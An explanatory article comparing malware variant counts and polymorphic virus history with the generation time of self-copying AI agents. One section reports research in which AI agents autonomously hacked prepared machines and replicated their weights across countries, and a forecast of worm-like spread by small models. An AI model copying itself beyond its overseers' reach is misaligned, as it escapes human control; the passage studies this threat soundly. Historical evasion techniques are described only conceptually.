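# Malware variant rates as a benchmark for generation time in self-copying AI agents

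## Malware samples, versions, families and the idea of generation time

Malware is any program that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, encrypt files and demand a ransom, or hand control of the machine to a stranger. Some malware has copied itself from one computer to the next since the 1980s, which makes it a natural comparison for estimating how quickly self-copying AI agents might change. Security companies log roughly half a million new malicious files a day. Some malware alters its own code each time it spreads, and groups of related programs change over months and years. Biologists use generation time to measure how quickly things reproduce. It is the average interval between the start of a parent and the start of its offspring. Whether any of the malware rates can serve as a digital equivalent depends on what changes in each case. Security researchers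 have terms for these changes, but they do not all use them the same way.

### From source code to a thousand files

Suppose a programmer writes a password stealer and calls it Teasel. It starts as source code, which is text that people can read and edit. A compiler translates it into an executable file, which an operating system can load and run. *The Polymorphism Maze*, a study of 66,160 malicious Windows files by Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues, divides such a file into twelve components. Some are headers that describe the layout, some hold the code and data, and some are optional extras at the end. One of those extras is the overlay, data after the end of the program proper that Windows ignores when it loads the file.

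Analysts tell files apart by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file's bytes, and changing a single byte changes the hash completely. Each malicious file with a distinct hash is one sample. Antivirus software also relies on signatures, which are patterns, such as a distinctive stretch of code, that mark a file as known malware. A good signature catches many files, ideally everything that descends from the same program.

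Teasel therefore soon stops being useful once antivirus companies have a signature for it, unless its author disguises it. The usual method is packing, in which a tool compresses or encrypts the executable and attaches a small routine that unwraps it when the file runs. Packing it again with a different encryption key changes the bytes on disk, and so the hash, but not the program inside. Doing this a thousand times produces a thousand samples of the same password stealer. In *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017) treat packing as a normal last step of malware development that ordinary software does not need. The thousand files are variants, meaning samples that differ in their bytes from other samples of the same version or family.

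A file can get a new hash without being packed. About a quarter of the files that Vitale and colleagues examined (18,315) were identical to at least one other file once the researchers removed the overlay. In one family, the files differed only in a 32-byte string, probably an identifier, and in another only in the version numbers in a header. A count of hashes gives each of these files the same weight as a newly written program.

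Now suppose the author adds a function that steals browser cookies. This makes a new version, because a version is defined by what the program's code does. Haq and colleagues count two samples as the same version if, once unpacked, they contain the same set of functions, the blocks of code that make up a program. Adding, removing or altering any function makes a new version, even if the change is a one-line bug fix. Renaming variables in the source code does not, because the finished program behaves as before. By this measure, the ten real families they studied averaged about 26 samples per version.

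Their method may count one version as two if a malware author compiles it with two compilers or wraps it with two packers. They acknowledge this but believe it is rare. It may be less rare than they believe, since Vitale and colleagues found eight families that each used at least 15 different off-the-shelf packers, although that alone does not show that malware authors put one version through several of them.

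### Where a family ends

The Teasel family is all the versions that descend from Teasel's code base, and a lineage is a line of descent within the family, from one version to the next. These definitions are harder to apply when another criminal buys the source code and turns it into ransomware.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no precise definition of a family, despite decades of research and thousands of papers. They define one as a set of samples with different hashes that derive from the same code base, and they expect its members to share behaviour and authors. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, which covers variants that come from a common code base or a common builder, a kit that generates customised malware. Teasel's ransomware offshoot has the same code base but a different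 author, so it belongs to the family if membership depends on code but not if it depends on authorship. For questions about descent, the code base is the better guide because it shows what was copied, regardless of who copied it.

Most family labels come from the names that antivirus products assign, and these are unreliable. *ClarAVy* (2025) presents a tool that combines the names from many products into one label. On MOTIF, a reference collection whose family names come from published threat reports, 18.64% of the scan reports could not be labelled correctly because no product had given the true name. Some products appear to use NukeSped, the name of one remote-access tool, for anything they connect with North Korea. Vitale and colleagues found that one "family" in a dataset they used was actually a commercial protection tool shared by unrelated programs. Measuring the rate of change within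 a family therefore depends on correct labels, because mislabelled files will look like very fast change.

### Generation time

In ecology, generation time is the time from a parent's birth until it produces offspring. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* (Kollepara, Poletto and Miller, 2026) explains that epidemiologists borrowed the idea for the time from when a person is infected until they infect someone else. In populations sorted by age, demographers define generation time as the mean age of mothers at the birth of their offspring. *A General Formula for the Generation Time* (Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre, 2013) extends the measure to life cycles divided into stages by something other than age, so it doesn't require a body that ages. For a program, the natural equivalent of birth is the moment a copy starts running.

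People easily confuse generation time with doubling time. If every copy starts *R* new copies after a time *T* and then stops, the population multiplies by *R* in each interval *T* and doubles every *T* × ln 2 / ln *R*. The two times are equal only when *R* is 2. With a generation time of one day and ten offspring per copy, the population doubles in a little over seven hours. Working out a program's generation time from its doubling time therefore also requires knowing how many offspring each copy leaves.

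Observed intervals can also mislead. When investigators trace new cases back to their sources while an outbreak is growing, the intervals come out too short, because most of the people who can pass the infection on were infected recently. Kollepara and colleagues give the simplest case, in which people infect others at a constant rate β and recover at a constant rate γ. The true mean interval is 1/γ, but tracing cases back during the growth phase gives 1/β. If people stay infectious for ten days on average and infect someone every five, the true mean is ten days and the traced mean is five. The same bias would presumably affect estimates of a fast-spreading program's generation time based on its first weeks.

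### Why the clock matters for evolution

Generation time matters here mainly because of evolution by natural selection, which requires more than reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's much-cited conditions. Individuals must differ. The differences must be at least partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Different variants must also leave different numbers of offspring.

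Lewontin's wording leaves out speed, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why that is a gap. He imagines two types whose members each split into two offspring of their own type, type A after one day and type B after two. Members of both types leave the same number of offspring, but type A doubles daily while type B grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, a day. If the types start in equal numbers, after ten days each founder of type A has 1,024 descendants and each founder of type B has 32, so type A makes up 97% of the population. Selection can therefore favour a shorter generation time in itself. A shorter generation time also gives a lineage more rounds of inheritance in a year.

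He remarks in passing that variation need not be random and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance. Deliberate changes can therefore contribute to evolution as well as accidental ones, and the theory can still apply to malware even though programmers write the changes and antivirus companies remove many of the copies.

Inheritance is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a new signature catches 900 of Teasel's thousand packed files. The surviving hundred differ from the rest in a way that helped them survive. But if the author makes next week's batch by packing the original program afresh, nothing that distinguished the survivors reaches the new files. Godfrey-Smith uses "culling" for cases like this, where deaths change the mix and nothing reproduces. He counts culling as part of evolution by natural selection, but not as enough by itself.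 The cookie-stealing function does carry over, since every later file will contain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's related point that a population can have a trait that goes with many offspring, and a trait that parents pass on, and still not evolve, if the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them.

So there are three things to ask of any change in a self-copying program, and they apply equally to a new hash, a rewritten virus and an edited AI agent:

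1. Do later copies inherit it?
2. Does it alter what the program can do, or how well it survives?
3. What event produces it, and how often does that event happen?

Repacking Teasel doesn't change what it does, but it helps somewhat by letting a file escape signatures for a while. It happens whenever the author runs the packer. The cookie function changes both what Teasel does and how well it succeeds, and changes of this kind happen whenever the author finds time to write something new. Neither event creates a copy on a victim's machine, so neither rate is a generation time, however regular it looks.

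### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, together with the software that lets it act. The model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, stored in a large file that ordinary use does not change. The scaffold, also called a harness, consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call and the ordinary code that connects them. Many agents also have stored memory, such as notes they save to disk and read later. *Dalek* (2026), which proposes a different architecture, describes the usual arrangement similarly, as a model that generates while memory, tools and workflows surround it. Changing the weights takes further training, but editing one line can change the scaffold, and saving one note can change the memory.

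Self-copying means that an agent sets up a complete, working replica of itself on another machine without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) says the agent must copy its weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the software the model needs to run). Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, add the prompt, and count a replication as successful once the new model answers requests. In one of their runs, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and then India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a generation. The researchers had prepared the target machines and made them easy to break into, so the figure is a poor guide to the pace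 on the open internet.

Commercial models that run only on their developers' servers cannot access their own weights, so in the same tests Claude Opus 4.6 installed an open-weight model instead. It succeeded in 81% of the runs that it did not refuse, but the copies were of the other model and did not extend Claude's own lineage. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) compare a self-copying agent to a worm, the kind of malware that spreads between computers without human help. They expect that small models on household devices could spread this way with a doubling time of days. The generation time could be longer or shorter than the doubling time.

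Copying a weight file reproduces it exactly, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model which reproduces only in this way replicates but cannot evolve. The scaffold and the memory are easier to alter, and an agent could pass on what it has written there. This would be Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of characteristics that a parent acquired during its life, in the sense used by *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which applies the term to learned improvements that later models or agents inherit.

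Hintze also built tiny language models that do make imperfect copies. Each one recites a short program, and running that program trains the next model to recite it. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the altered ones could reproduce, because almost any change to the program broke it. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the computer skips. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its children had the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. This copying error produced a heritable change that does not affect what the program does.

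## How new malware is counted, and what the daily total measures

Companies that count malware usually have only a file and the time they received it, whereas Hintze could identify the parent of every tiny model in the experiment. The companies' daily totals suggest rapid change, and someone looking for a digital generation time might start with them. What the totals measure depends on how a file comes to be counted.

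### How a file enters the count

Suppose Teasel's author releases a thousand freshly packed files one Monday. Some will reach honeypots, decoy machines that researchers leave open to attack to record what arrives. Others will land on computers whose antivirus software reports them to its maker. The statistics in *The number of the year* (2025), an annual announcement by the antivirus company Kaspersky, come from a network of such computers. Collectors also share files and web addresses with one another. AVLab, a Polish lab that tests antivirus products, gathers live addresses from public feeds, honeypots, and open and closed groups on the messaging service Telegram, according to its *Awards Product of the Year 2026* (2026).

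The same Teasel file will probably turn up several times, perhaps in a honeypot and on two customers' laptops. To avoid processing duplicates, the collector computes the file's hash and looks it up in a database. AVLab uses the standard SHA-256 hash function and drops any file it has already analysed. It then examines the rest on Windows machines, using hundreds of detection rules based on common attack techniques. AVLab does this to choose test material, not to publish a total, but anyone who counts new malware also has to discard known files and decide which of the others are malicious.

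Because duplicate hashes are removed, the daily total rises when somebody changes a file's bytes, but exact copying barely affects it. A worm that sends an identical file to a million machines adds one to the total, while Teasel, which never copies itself, adds up to a thousand on Monday alone. A self-copying AI agent that carried the same weight file from machine to machine would add one at most, and perhaps none, because many people also have open-weight models on their computers that they downloaded on purpose.

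Labelling is the last step, and it often fails. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOT*, collected the source code of Windows malware from GitHub, where programmers publish their work. They uploaded 1,161 executables from the collection to VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than seventy antivirus products. Only 9.6% received a family name, and 31.7% a class such as worm or ransomware. Hobby projects on GitHub may well be harder to name than the malware that criminals distribute widely, so a commercial collector might label a much larger share. The daily total doesn't depend on labels, so it can include a file with no known family, version or parent.

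### The published totals

Kaspersky reported an average of 500,000 malicious files a day from November 2024 to October 2025. That was 7% more than a year earlier, which implies an earlier average of about 467,000 a day. Kaspersky's chart shows the average daily number of malicious files that its products detected, and Kaspersky does not describe these files as new. If a file that circulates for a week is counted on each of the seven days, the number of new files a day is below 500,000, possibly far below.

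The other commonly quoted figure comes from AV-TEST, a German institute that tests security software. Its *Malware* page gives "over 450,000" new programs a day. That number includes potentially unwanted applications, such as aggressive adware, which are a nuisance but not clearly criminal. A bigger problem is that the page carried the same sentence in July 2022, so the figure may be out of date.

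AV-TEST's database, AV-ATLAS, points to a rate below 450,000 a day, which would add up to 164 million in a year. In December 2022 the AV-ATLAS Twitter account announced that the database had grown by 98,084,563 samples that year. Neowin reproduced the post in *2022 sees over 5000 times new Windows malware vs macOS*. Li and colleagues took a later figure from the same database, more than 107 million malicious or potentially unwanted applications in the twelve months to July 2025. The most likely explanation is that nobody has updated the 450,000 figure on AV-TEST's web page. AV-TEST's most recent announcement, from March 2026, covers only Windows and reports that registered samples grew from 920 million to 995 million between 2024 and 2025.

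Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a count of new malware variants. Its 2023 report put the count at around 250,000 a day, according to the trade site B2B Cyber Security. The count rose by 26% in the year to mid-2024, according to the industry network Silicon Saxony, and fell by about 9% the next year, according to *BSI IT Status Report 2025*, a summary by the software company mgm. Kaspersky's count rose over a period that overlaps the year of that fall by eight months.

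The table converts yearly totals to daily averages. Its oldest entry comes from PandaLabs, the research arm of the antivirus company Panda Security.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Files a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLabs | 2011 | New malware | 73,000 |
| AV-TEST | 2018 | New malware | 376,639 |
| Neowin, quoting AV-ATLAS | 2022, to 22 December | Growth of the malware database | about 275,000 |
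| Silicon Saxony, quoting the BSI | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | New malware variants | 309,000 |
| mgm, quoting the BSI | July 2024 to June 2025 | New malware variants | 280,000 |
| Li and colleagues, quoting AV-ATLAS | Year to July 2025 | New malicious or potentially unwanted applications | about 293,000 |
| AV-TEST | 2024 to 2025 | Windows malware only | about 205,000 |
| Kaspersky | November 2024 to October 2025 | Malicious files its products detected | 500,000 |

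The figure in the last row is seven times the figure in the first, from fourteen years earlier, but the two companies had different customers and counted different things. A company that sells its software in more countries will see more files even if criminals produce no more of them. The figures also can't be added together to get a total, because collectors share files and the same file can be in several databases.

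Daily counts depend heavily on how widely the collector gathers samples. MalShare, a public repository, held about 10.8 million samples in April 2026 after more than twelve years of collecting, according to its *Platform Statistics*. That averages about 2,400 a day, or one for every two hundred that Kaspersky reports. Almost 30% of MalShare's samples are HTML files, the format of ordinary web pages, so a "sample" in a repository need not be a program.

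Comparisons within one collector's data are safer. If AV-TEST counted the same way throughout, its daily rate fell by roughly a fifth between 2018 and the year to July 2025, even though the later figure includes unwanted applications and the earlier one covers only malware. The Windows rate changed little, from about 192,000 samples a day in 2018 (51.08% of AV-TEST's new malware) to 205,000 in the latest announcement. Criminals gained a great deal of automation over those seven years, with little effect on this measure. Malware production may have levelled off, or only AV-TEST's collection may have.

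### Files that inflate the total and attacks that leave none

Much of any total consists of modified copies of old programs. Li and colleagues note that many of the year's 107 million applications were variants of known malware. AV-TEST counted 78,186 variants in 2018, or 214 a day, of Mirai, a program that takes over routers, cameras and other connected devices. These were not all newly written versions, since changing a setting slightly or compiling the same source code for another kind of processor produces a different file.

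Viruses also inflate the total. A classic computer virus inserts its own code into other programs, so one virus that infects a calculator, a game and a printer driver creates three new malicious files. Viruses made up 21.06% of the Windows malware that AV-TEST recorded in 2018, or about 40,000 files a day. Truncated files, which a broken download has cut short, add to the total too, because each has its own hash even if it cannot run, as some cannot.

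The count also misses some malware. In Li and colleagues' collection, 9.9% of the uploaded files were malicious by their developers' own description, yet no product on VirusTotal flagged them. Some of the programs passed every scanner even though they contained functions copied, with their names unchanged, from XOR-USB, malware from 2009. As with the missing family labels, files from GitHub are a poor sample of what criminals use, and antivirus companies have little reason to write a signature for a file that nobody distributes. Still, the figure shows that a collector can have a malicious file, scan it and leave it out of the count.

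A larger gap comes from intruders who use no malicious file. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the company's detections in 2025 were malware-free. The share was 51% in 2020, then 62%, 71%, 75% and 79% over the next four years. In these attacks, a person logs in with a genuine password or talks an employee into granting access, then uses the victim's own administrative tools.

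One of the report's cases shows that an attack may leave little malware to collect. A criminal group that CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of an American law firm to give it access to a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. In under three minutes the intruders had downloaded and run WinSCP, a file-transfer tool. When a firewall blocked the connection, they switched to Google Drive, and they were trying to move files out about four minutes after getting in. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the theft was complete. Every program involved was legitimate, so the attack would have added nothing to Kaspersky's total or AV-TEST's.

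The 82% is a share of detections among CrowdStrike's customers, not of all attacks. Malicious files still circulate despite its rise. Kaspersky reported that 33% of its users encountered threats on the device itself in 2025, a category that includes malware on USB drives and in installers. Even so, a self-copying agent that spread with stolen passwords and standard administrative tools could reproduce for weeks without adding a new file to any malware database.

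### From files per day to generation time

A daily total of half a million files, or one every 0.17 seconds, is the birth rate of the whole malware population. Turning it into a generation time requires the size of that population. For comparison, roughly 130 million human babies are born each year, about one every quarter of a second. That interval is far shorter than a human generation because there are so many people.

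The simplest conversion assumes that *N* lines of malware are alive at any moment, and that each of them produces one new file every *T* days. Births per day, *B*, are then

*B* = *N* / *T*, and so *T* = *N* / *B*.

If *B* is 500,000, ten million living lines give a *T* of 20 days, and 50,000 lines give a *T* of 2.4 hours. Nobody knows *N*, and neither guess is absurd, so the same *B* fits copying intervals that differ by a factor of 200. The disagreement over *B* looks minor by comparison, since using the 293,000 from AV-ATLAS changes the first answer from 20 days to 34.

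Measuring *N* would require a record of when each file drops out of use as well as when it first appears. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only for a short period and that few pose a permanent threat, which suggests that *N* is a small fraction of the billion or so files in its database. Even a good estimate of *N* would not give the generation time. In a population of steady size, *N* equals the number of births per day, *B*, multiplied by the average lifetime. Dividing *N* by *B* therefore gives the average time a file stays in circulation, not its age when it produces another.

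For humans, dividing the population by annual births overestimates generation time by more than a factor of two. Eight billion people divided by 130 million births a year gives about 62 years, while the demographers' measure, the average age of mothers at childbirth, is about 28.

It also assumes that every file has offspring, which causes a larger error. Suppose Teasel's author keeps the original program and packs a thousand copies of it every day. There is one living line and there are a thousand births a day, so the formula gives a *T* of 86 seconds. But none of those copies ever produces another. After 300 days there are 300,000 of them, all one generation from the original.

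Generation time is defined as the interval from the start of a file's parent to the start of the file itself. The only parent here is the original, which dates from day 0, and its offspring have arrived evenly over 300 days. The average interval is therefore about 150 days, compared with 86 seconds by the other method, and it will keep growing for as long as the author reuses the same original. Neither number measures how fast Teasel is changing, because it has not changed during those 300 days.

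To measure generation time, a collector would need to match each file to the file it came from and have a starting time for both. Malware databases are not organized around such pairs. Their dates are also poor starting times, because a file may circulate for weeks before it reaches any honeypot or customer. Li and colleagues collected only from GitHub, partly because it records every project's development history, which gave them actual dates.

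For most malware, the parent isn't a file on a victim's machine. Trojans, which pose as something harmless and rely on people to spread them, made up 62.51% of the Windows malware that AV-TEST recorded in 2018. Viruses and worms, which copy themselves, together made up less than 28%. Worms that spread unchanged hardly show up in a count of distinct files, so that share is a poor measure of how much copying they did. By contrast, when a virus infects a program, the new file in the database is a true offspring, and its parent was running shortly before, usually on the same computer.

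## Viruses that change their code with each infection

Some viruses change their code every time they infect a file, so they produce new variants at close to the rate they reproduce. This makes them the most promising malware for estimating a generation time. They may not evolve at that rate, however, because most changes between a parent and its copy are not passed on to later copies.

The earliest file viruses didn't change their code between infections. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains how they worked on DOS, the operating system of most PCs before Windows. The virus altered the starting point of the program it infected, so that the virus ran first whenever somebody opened the program. It infected more files and then let the program run as usual. An antivirus researcher with a few infected files could take a signature from any sequence of bytes that every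 copy shared and no other program contained.

### From a fixed decryptor to a new one for every copy

Virus writers first responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a body, which contains its main code, and a decryptor, a short routine that unscrambles the body when the infected program starts. Before infecting the next file, the virus scrambles a fresh copy of its body, usually with a different key. Nachenberg illustrates this by shifting letters along the alphabet, so that VIRUS becomes WJSVT with a key of one and XKTWU with a key of two.

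The decryptor has to stay readable so the computer can run it. Cascade, one of the first encrypted DOS viruses, had the same decryptor in every copy. According to Nachenberg, most such decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was enough for a signature. Signatures this short sometimes matched harmless programs, so scanners then tried to undo the encryption, which was usually simple, and looked for the virus body underneath.

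An oligomorphic virus picks its decryptor from a limited set. Whale, from 1990, had a few dozen. Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, part of a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, reports that a couple of dozen search strings were enough to find it. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie (2001) describe a later Windows virus, Memorial, that could build 96 different decryptors. Detecting it with 96 signatures was possible but impractical, so most antivirus products decrypted the virus body and searched that instead. Some of the products Ször and Ferrie tested still missed some copies.

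Polymorphic viruses have no such fixed set. *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006), an article in the malware trade journal Virus Bulletin, puts the number of decryptors they can produce at nearly infinite. The first polymorphic virus was 1260, which the American programmer Mark Washburn based on an older virus, Vienna. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it in Virus Bulletin (1990). Its decryptor did the same job as Cascade's with much the same instructions, but 1260 scattered a random number of useless instructions among the working ones and sometimes reordered the working ones where the order didn't matter.

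Skulason found that the longest run of bytes common to all files infected with 1260 was three. The Dr Solomon's history gives two. Either is too short for a signature, because any of the roughly 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences will turn up by chance in plenty of uninfected files. Detecting 1260 required a small program that examined the start of the virus and checked whether the working instructions were all present, in any order. Many antivirus companies relied on search strings that other people had extracted, and according to the Dr Solomon's history, many products still could not detect Washburn's viruses two years later.

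### Engines as separate products

Washburn had built the variation into his own viruses, but the Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger turned it into a component that others could use. In 1991 he threatened a virus with four billion forms, according to Computer Knowledge's *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*. The Mutation Engine, or MtE, appeared in January 1992 as a ready-compiled module, with the source code of a simple virus and instructions for joining the two. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported in May 1992 that he had told a British magazine the engine was "far from perfect" but good enough to show the idea.

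Antivirus companies expected a flood of MtE viruses. The better research teams quickly shipped detectors that found 90% to 99% of copies, and later shipped ones that found them all. By then, a scanner that could detect one MtE virus could detect nearly all of them, because they shared an engine. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* puts the number of viruses that ever used the engine at a dozen or two.

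Other engines followed. In 1993 Masouf Khafir, of the Dutch group Trident, released the Trident Polymorphic Engine and then updated versions of it. Computer Knowledge's *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* describes it as much harder than MtE to detect reliably and very prone to causing false alarms. In Britain, Christopher Pile, an unemployed programmer in Plymouth who called himself the Black Baron, wrote SMEG (Simulated Metamorphic Encryption Generator). Despite its name, the engine was polymorphic, so the body of the virus under the encryption did not change. Pile used it in two viruses, Pathogen and Queeg. Virus Bulletin (1994) reported in May that Pathogen was spreading in the UK and that many companies' software did not detect it.

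SMEG added no new principle, but its output was unfamiliar, so a detector tuned to MtE's decryptors was presumably little help against it. The Independent reported that Pile also released the engine on its own and that his activities cost one company £500,000. *Regina v Christopher Pile* (Bates, 1996), written by the prosecution's expert witness, recounts that in November 1995 Pile became the first person in the UK to receive a prison sentence for writing and distributing viruses. He was sentenced to 18 months.

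### Running the virus to reveal its body

Antivirus researchers used to write a separate detection program by hand for each polymorphic virus. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) puts the work at days or months. In the mid-1990s, antivirus companies adopted scanners that let the virus decrypt its own body, which it has to do before it can do anything else, and then check the decrypted code. This way, the scanner doesn't need to recognize the decryptor.

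The scanner runs the suspect file in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor, so that the file can do no damage. Whatever form the decryptor takes, it unscrambles the virus body into the emulator's memory. At regular intervals, the scanner checks the parts of memory that have changed for signatures of known virus bodies. According to Nachenberg, some mutation engines could generate billions of billions of billions of decryptors, but the scanner needs only one signature for the body they all unscramble.

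The difficulty is deciding when to stop emulating a file. Most files are clean, and there is no way to tell in advance whether a virus will appear. Nachenberg estimates that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but users would not tolerate a scanner that slow. Stopping after 15 instructions would miss some. He compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will finish.

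Nachenberg reports that virus writers often spent weeks or even months on an elaborate engine, and that a researcher with an emulator could add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours. Four years later, Ször and Ferrie gave a similar comparison of weeks or months against a few minutes to a few days. All three worked for Symantec, which sold this technology.

### Viruses with no constant body

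A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body, including the engine that does the rewriting, so no fixed code ever appears in memory for an emulator to detect. Ször and Ferrie quote the antivirus researcher Igor Muttik's definition, "Metamorphics are body-polymorphics."

A few metamorphic viruses existed for DOS, but Windows versions developed quickly from the end of 1998. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions in the same order and changed only which registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) each instruction used. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which allows 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. Evol, from July 2000, replaced instructions with longer equivalents and disguised the fixed numbers its code relied on.

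Zmist, which the Russian virus writer Zombie released in early 2001, added a technique that Ször and Ferrie call code integration. It took the host program apart into its smallest pieces, moved them to make room, inserted its own code among them and rebuilt a working program with all the internal references corrected. Earlier viruses had attached themselves to the host. Code integration needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their tests, and they doubt that even Zombie expected it to work so well.

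Simile, which Virus Bulletin (2004) groups with Evol and Zmist, followed in March 2002. Its author, who used the name Mental Driller, devoted about 90% of its code to rewriting the virus. The rest infected files and displayed a political message on certain dates. Simile rewrote itself before it looked for files to infect.

The rewriting changes the virus's code but not its behaviour, so defenders can look for the behaviour. Every copy of one class of ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, makes the same request to the operating system with the same values in the same registers, even though the instructions before it differ. An emulator that pauses at such requests can recognise the pattern. Ször and Ferrie note that most products still sometimes missed ACG in tests.

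### What a copy inherits

The table sorts the four kinds of virus by which parts differ between copies and which parts every copy gets from its parent.

| Kind | Examples | Differs from copy to copy | Inherited unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Cascade | Usually the key, and so the scrambled bytes | Body and decryptor |
| Oligomorphic | Whale, Memorial | Key, and a choice from a limited set of decryptors | Body, including the means of making the set |
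| Polymorphic | 1260, MtE viruses, Pathogen | Key and a newly built decryptor | Body, including the engine |
| Metamorphic | Evol, Zmist, Simile | Instructions throughout the body | What the instructions do, if the engine works as intended |

The body of a polymorphic virus preserves reliable evidence of its descent. Skulason could trace 1260 to the version of the Vienna code that Ralf Burger had printed in a book on computer viruses, because Washburn had copied that version's deliberate alterations along with the rest. The decryptor can't be used this way, because the engine builds a new one from random numbers each time, and the parent's decryptor has no influence on it.

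Nachenberg argues that the engines in polymorphic viruses only "simulate" mutation. Real random changes to a virus's machine code would most likely crash the host program and alert the user. Living things have enough offspring to tolerate a high failure rate, but in his view a computer virus cannot take that risk.

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for what this does to selection. In the breeder's equation,

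*R* = *h*²*S*,

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the average of the chosen parents lies above the average of the whole population. The response, *R*, is how far the average of their offspring lies above that same population average. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that passes to their offspring, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose a signature based on the decryptor catches 800 of 1,000 copies of a polymorphic virus. Each copy scores 1 if it escapes and 0 if it doesn't. The population average is 0.2 and the survivors' average is 1, so the difference, *S*, is 0.8. Each of the 200 survivors then makes five copies, which brings the population back to 1,000.

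If the engine redraws each decryptor, *h*² and *R* are both 0. The new generation's average is 0.2 again, and the same signature catches another 800. While this continues, the population stays at 1,000 and the virus gets no better at escaping, although every generation contains a thousand new variants. If copies inherited their parents' decryptors exactly, *h*² would be 1 and *R* would be 0.8. All 1,000 copies would escape, and the population would grow to 5,000, then 25,000, until someone wrote a new signature. With *h*² at 0.25, 40% of the next generation would escape.

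Something like the *h*² = 0 case happened with MtE. In tests by the Bulgarian researcher Vesselin Bontchev, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie point out that if a user kept replacing the detected files from clean backups, the missed share on that computer could reach 100%. If the virus reinfects every replaced file between scans, 10% of the new infections go undetected each time and remain on the computer. The scanner then misses 65% of the infected files after ten scans and 99% after 44.

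This is only culling in Godfrey-Smith's sense, although it looks like a virus adapting to a scanner. The survivors have accumulated without passing on what saved them. If someone carried one of those undetected files to another computer with the same scanner, the scanner would catch about 90% of the copies that file made there.

Metamorphic viruses are a harder case because each rewrite starts from the parent's current code. Ször and Ferrie show that two fixed numbers in the virus Evol appear plainly in an early generation and in disguise in a later one. A signature based on those numbers detects nothing beyond the third generation. A line that has lost the pattern will presumably seldom regain it by chance, so nearly all its descendants would also escape that signature, and selection could favour the lines that had changed most.

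The virus's lines still pass on only a difference in appearance. Selection would last only as long as defenders relied on that one pattern, and an emulator that recognises the virus by its behaviour catches every line equally. The lines then survive equally well, so *S* is zero and heritability no longer matters.

### Better engines

A polymorphic virus does pass the quality of its engine to its copies unchanged. Two viruses might face the same scanner, one with an engine that lets 20% of copies escape and the other with an engine that lets 30% escape. If every survivor makes five copies, the first population stays level and the second grows by half in each generation, reaching about 58 times its original size after ten generations. Selection between viruses can therefore favour better engines quite strongly.

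Each of these viruses passes the same engine to every copy, so any improvement to the engine has to come from a person. Khafir updated the Trident engine, and Pile's first release of SMEG was version 0.1, a number that Pathogen displayed on screen, according to F-Secure. MtE appeared in January 1992, Trident's engine in 1993 and Pathogen by May 1994, so these well-known engines came roughly a year apart. Other writers released engines too, so new ones appeared more often than that, but still weeks or months apart, while a virus could copy itself within minutes.

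A programmer's new version could also displace an old one directly. Yankee Doodle, an early virus, removed older versions of itself from files it found and infected those files with the newer version. This is a clear case of inherited advantage, though the advantage again came from the programmer rather than the copying process. Engines also had a drawback for virus writers, because every copy carried its engine and an analyst with one infected file could therefore produce all the others. Malware distributors later avoided this weakness by keeping engines on their own servers.

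### Accidental changes that copies passed on

In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011, first written in 2008), Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami distinguish "cryptic" variation, which changes how a virus looks, from functional variation, which changes what it does. Polymorphic and metamorphic engines produce only the cryptic kind. Iliopoulos and colleagues found no malware designed to change its function from one generation to the next, and they cite a 1994 review by Eugene Spafford that reached the same conclusion.

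Their further claim that no copy can reproduce more successfully than another without functional variation is too strong. The MtE copies that a scanner missed outlasted the others because of their appearance, but such copies cannot pass the advantage on.

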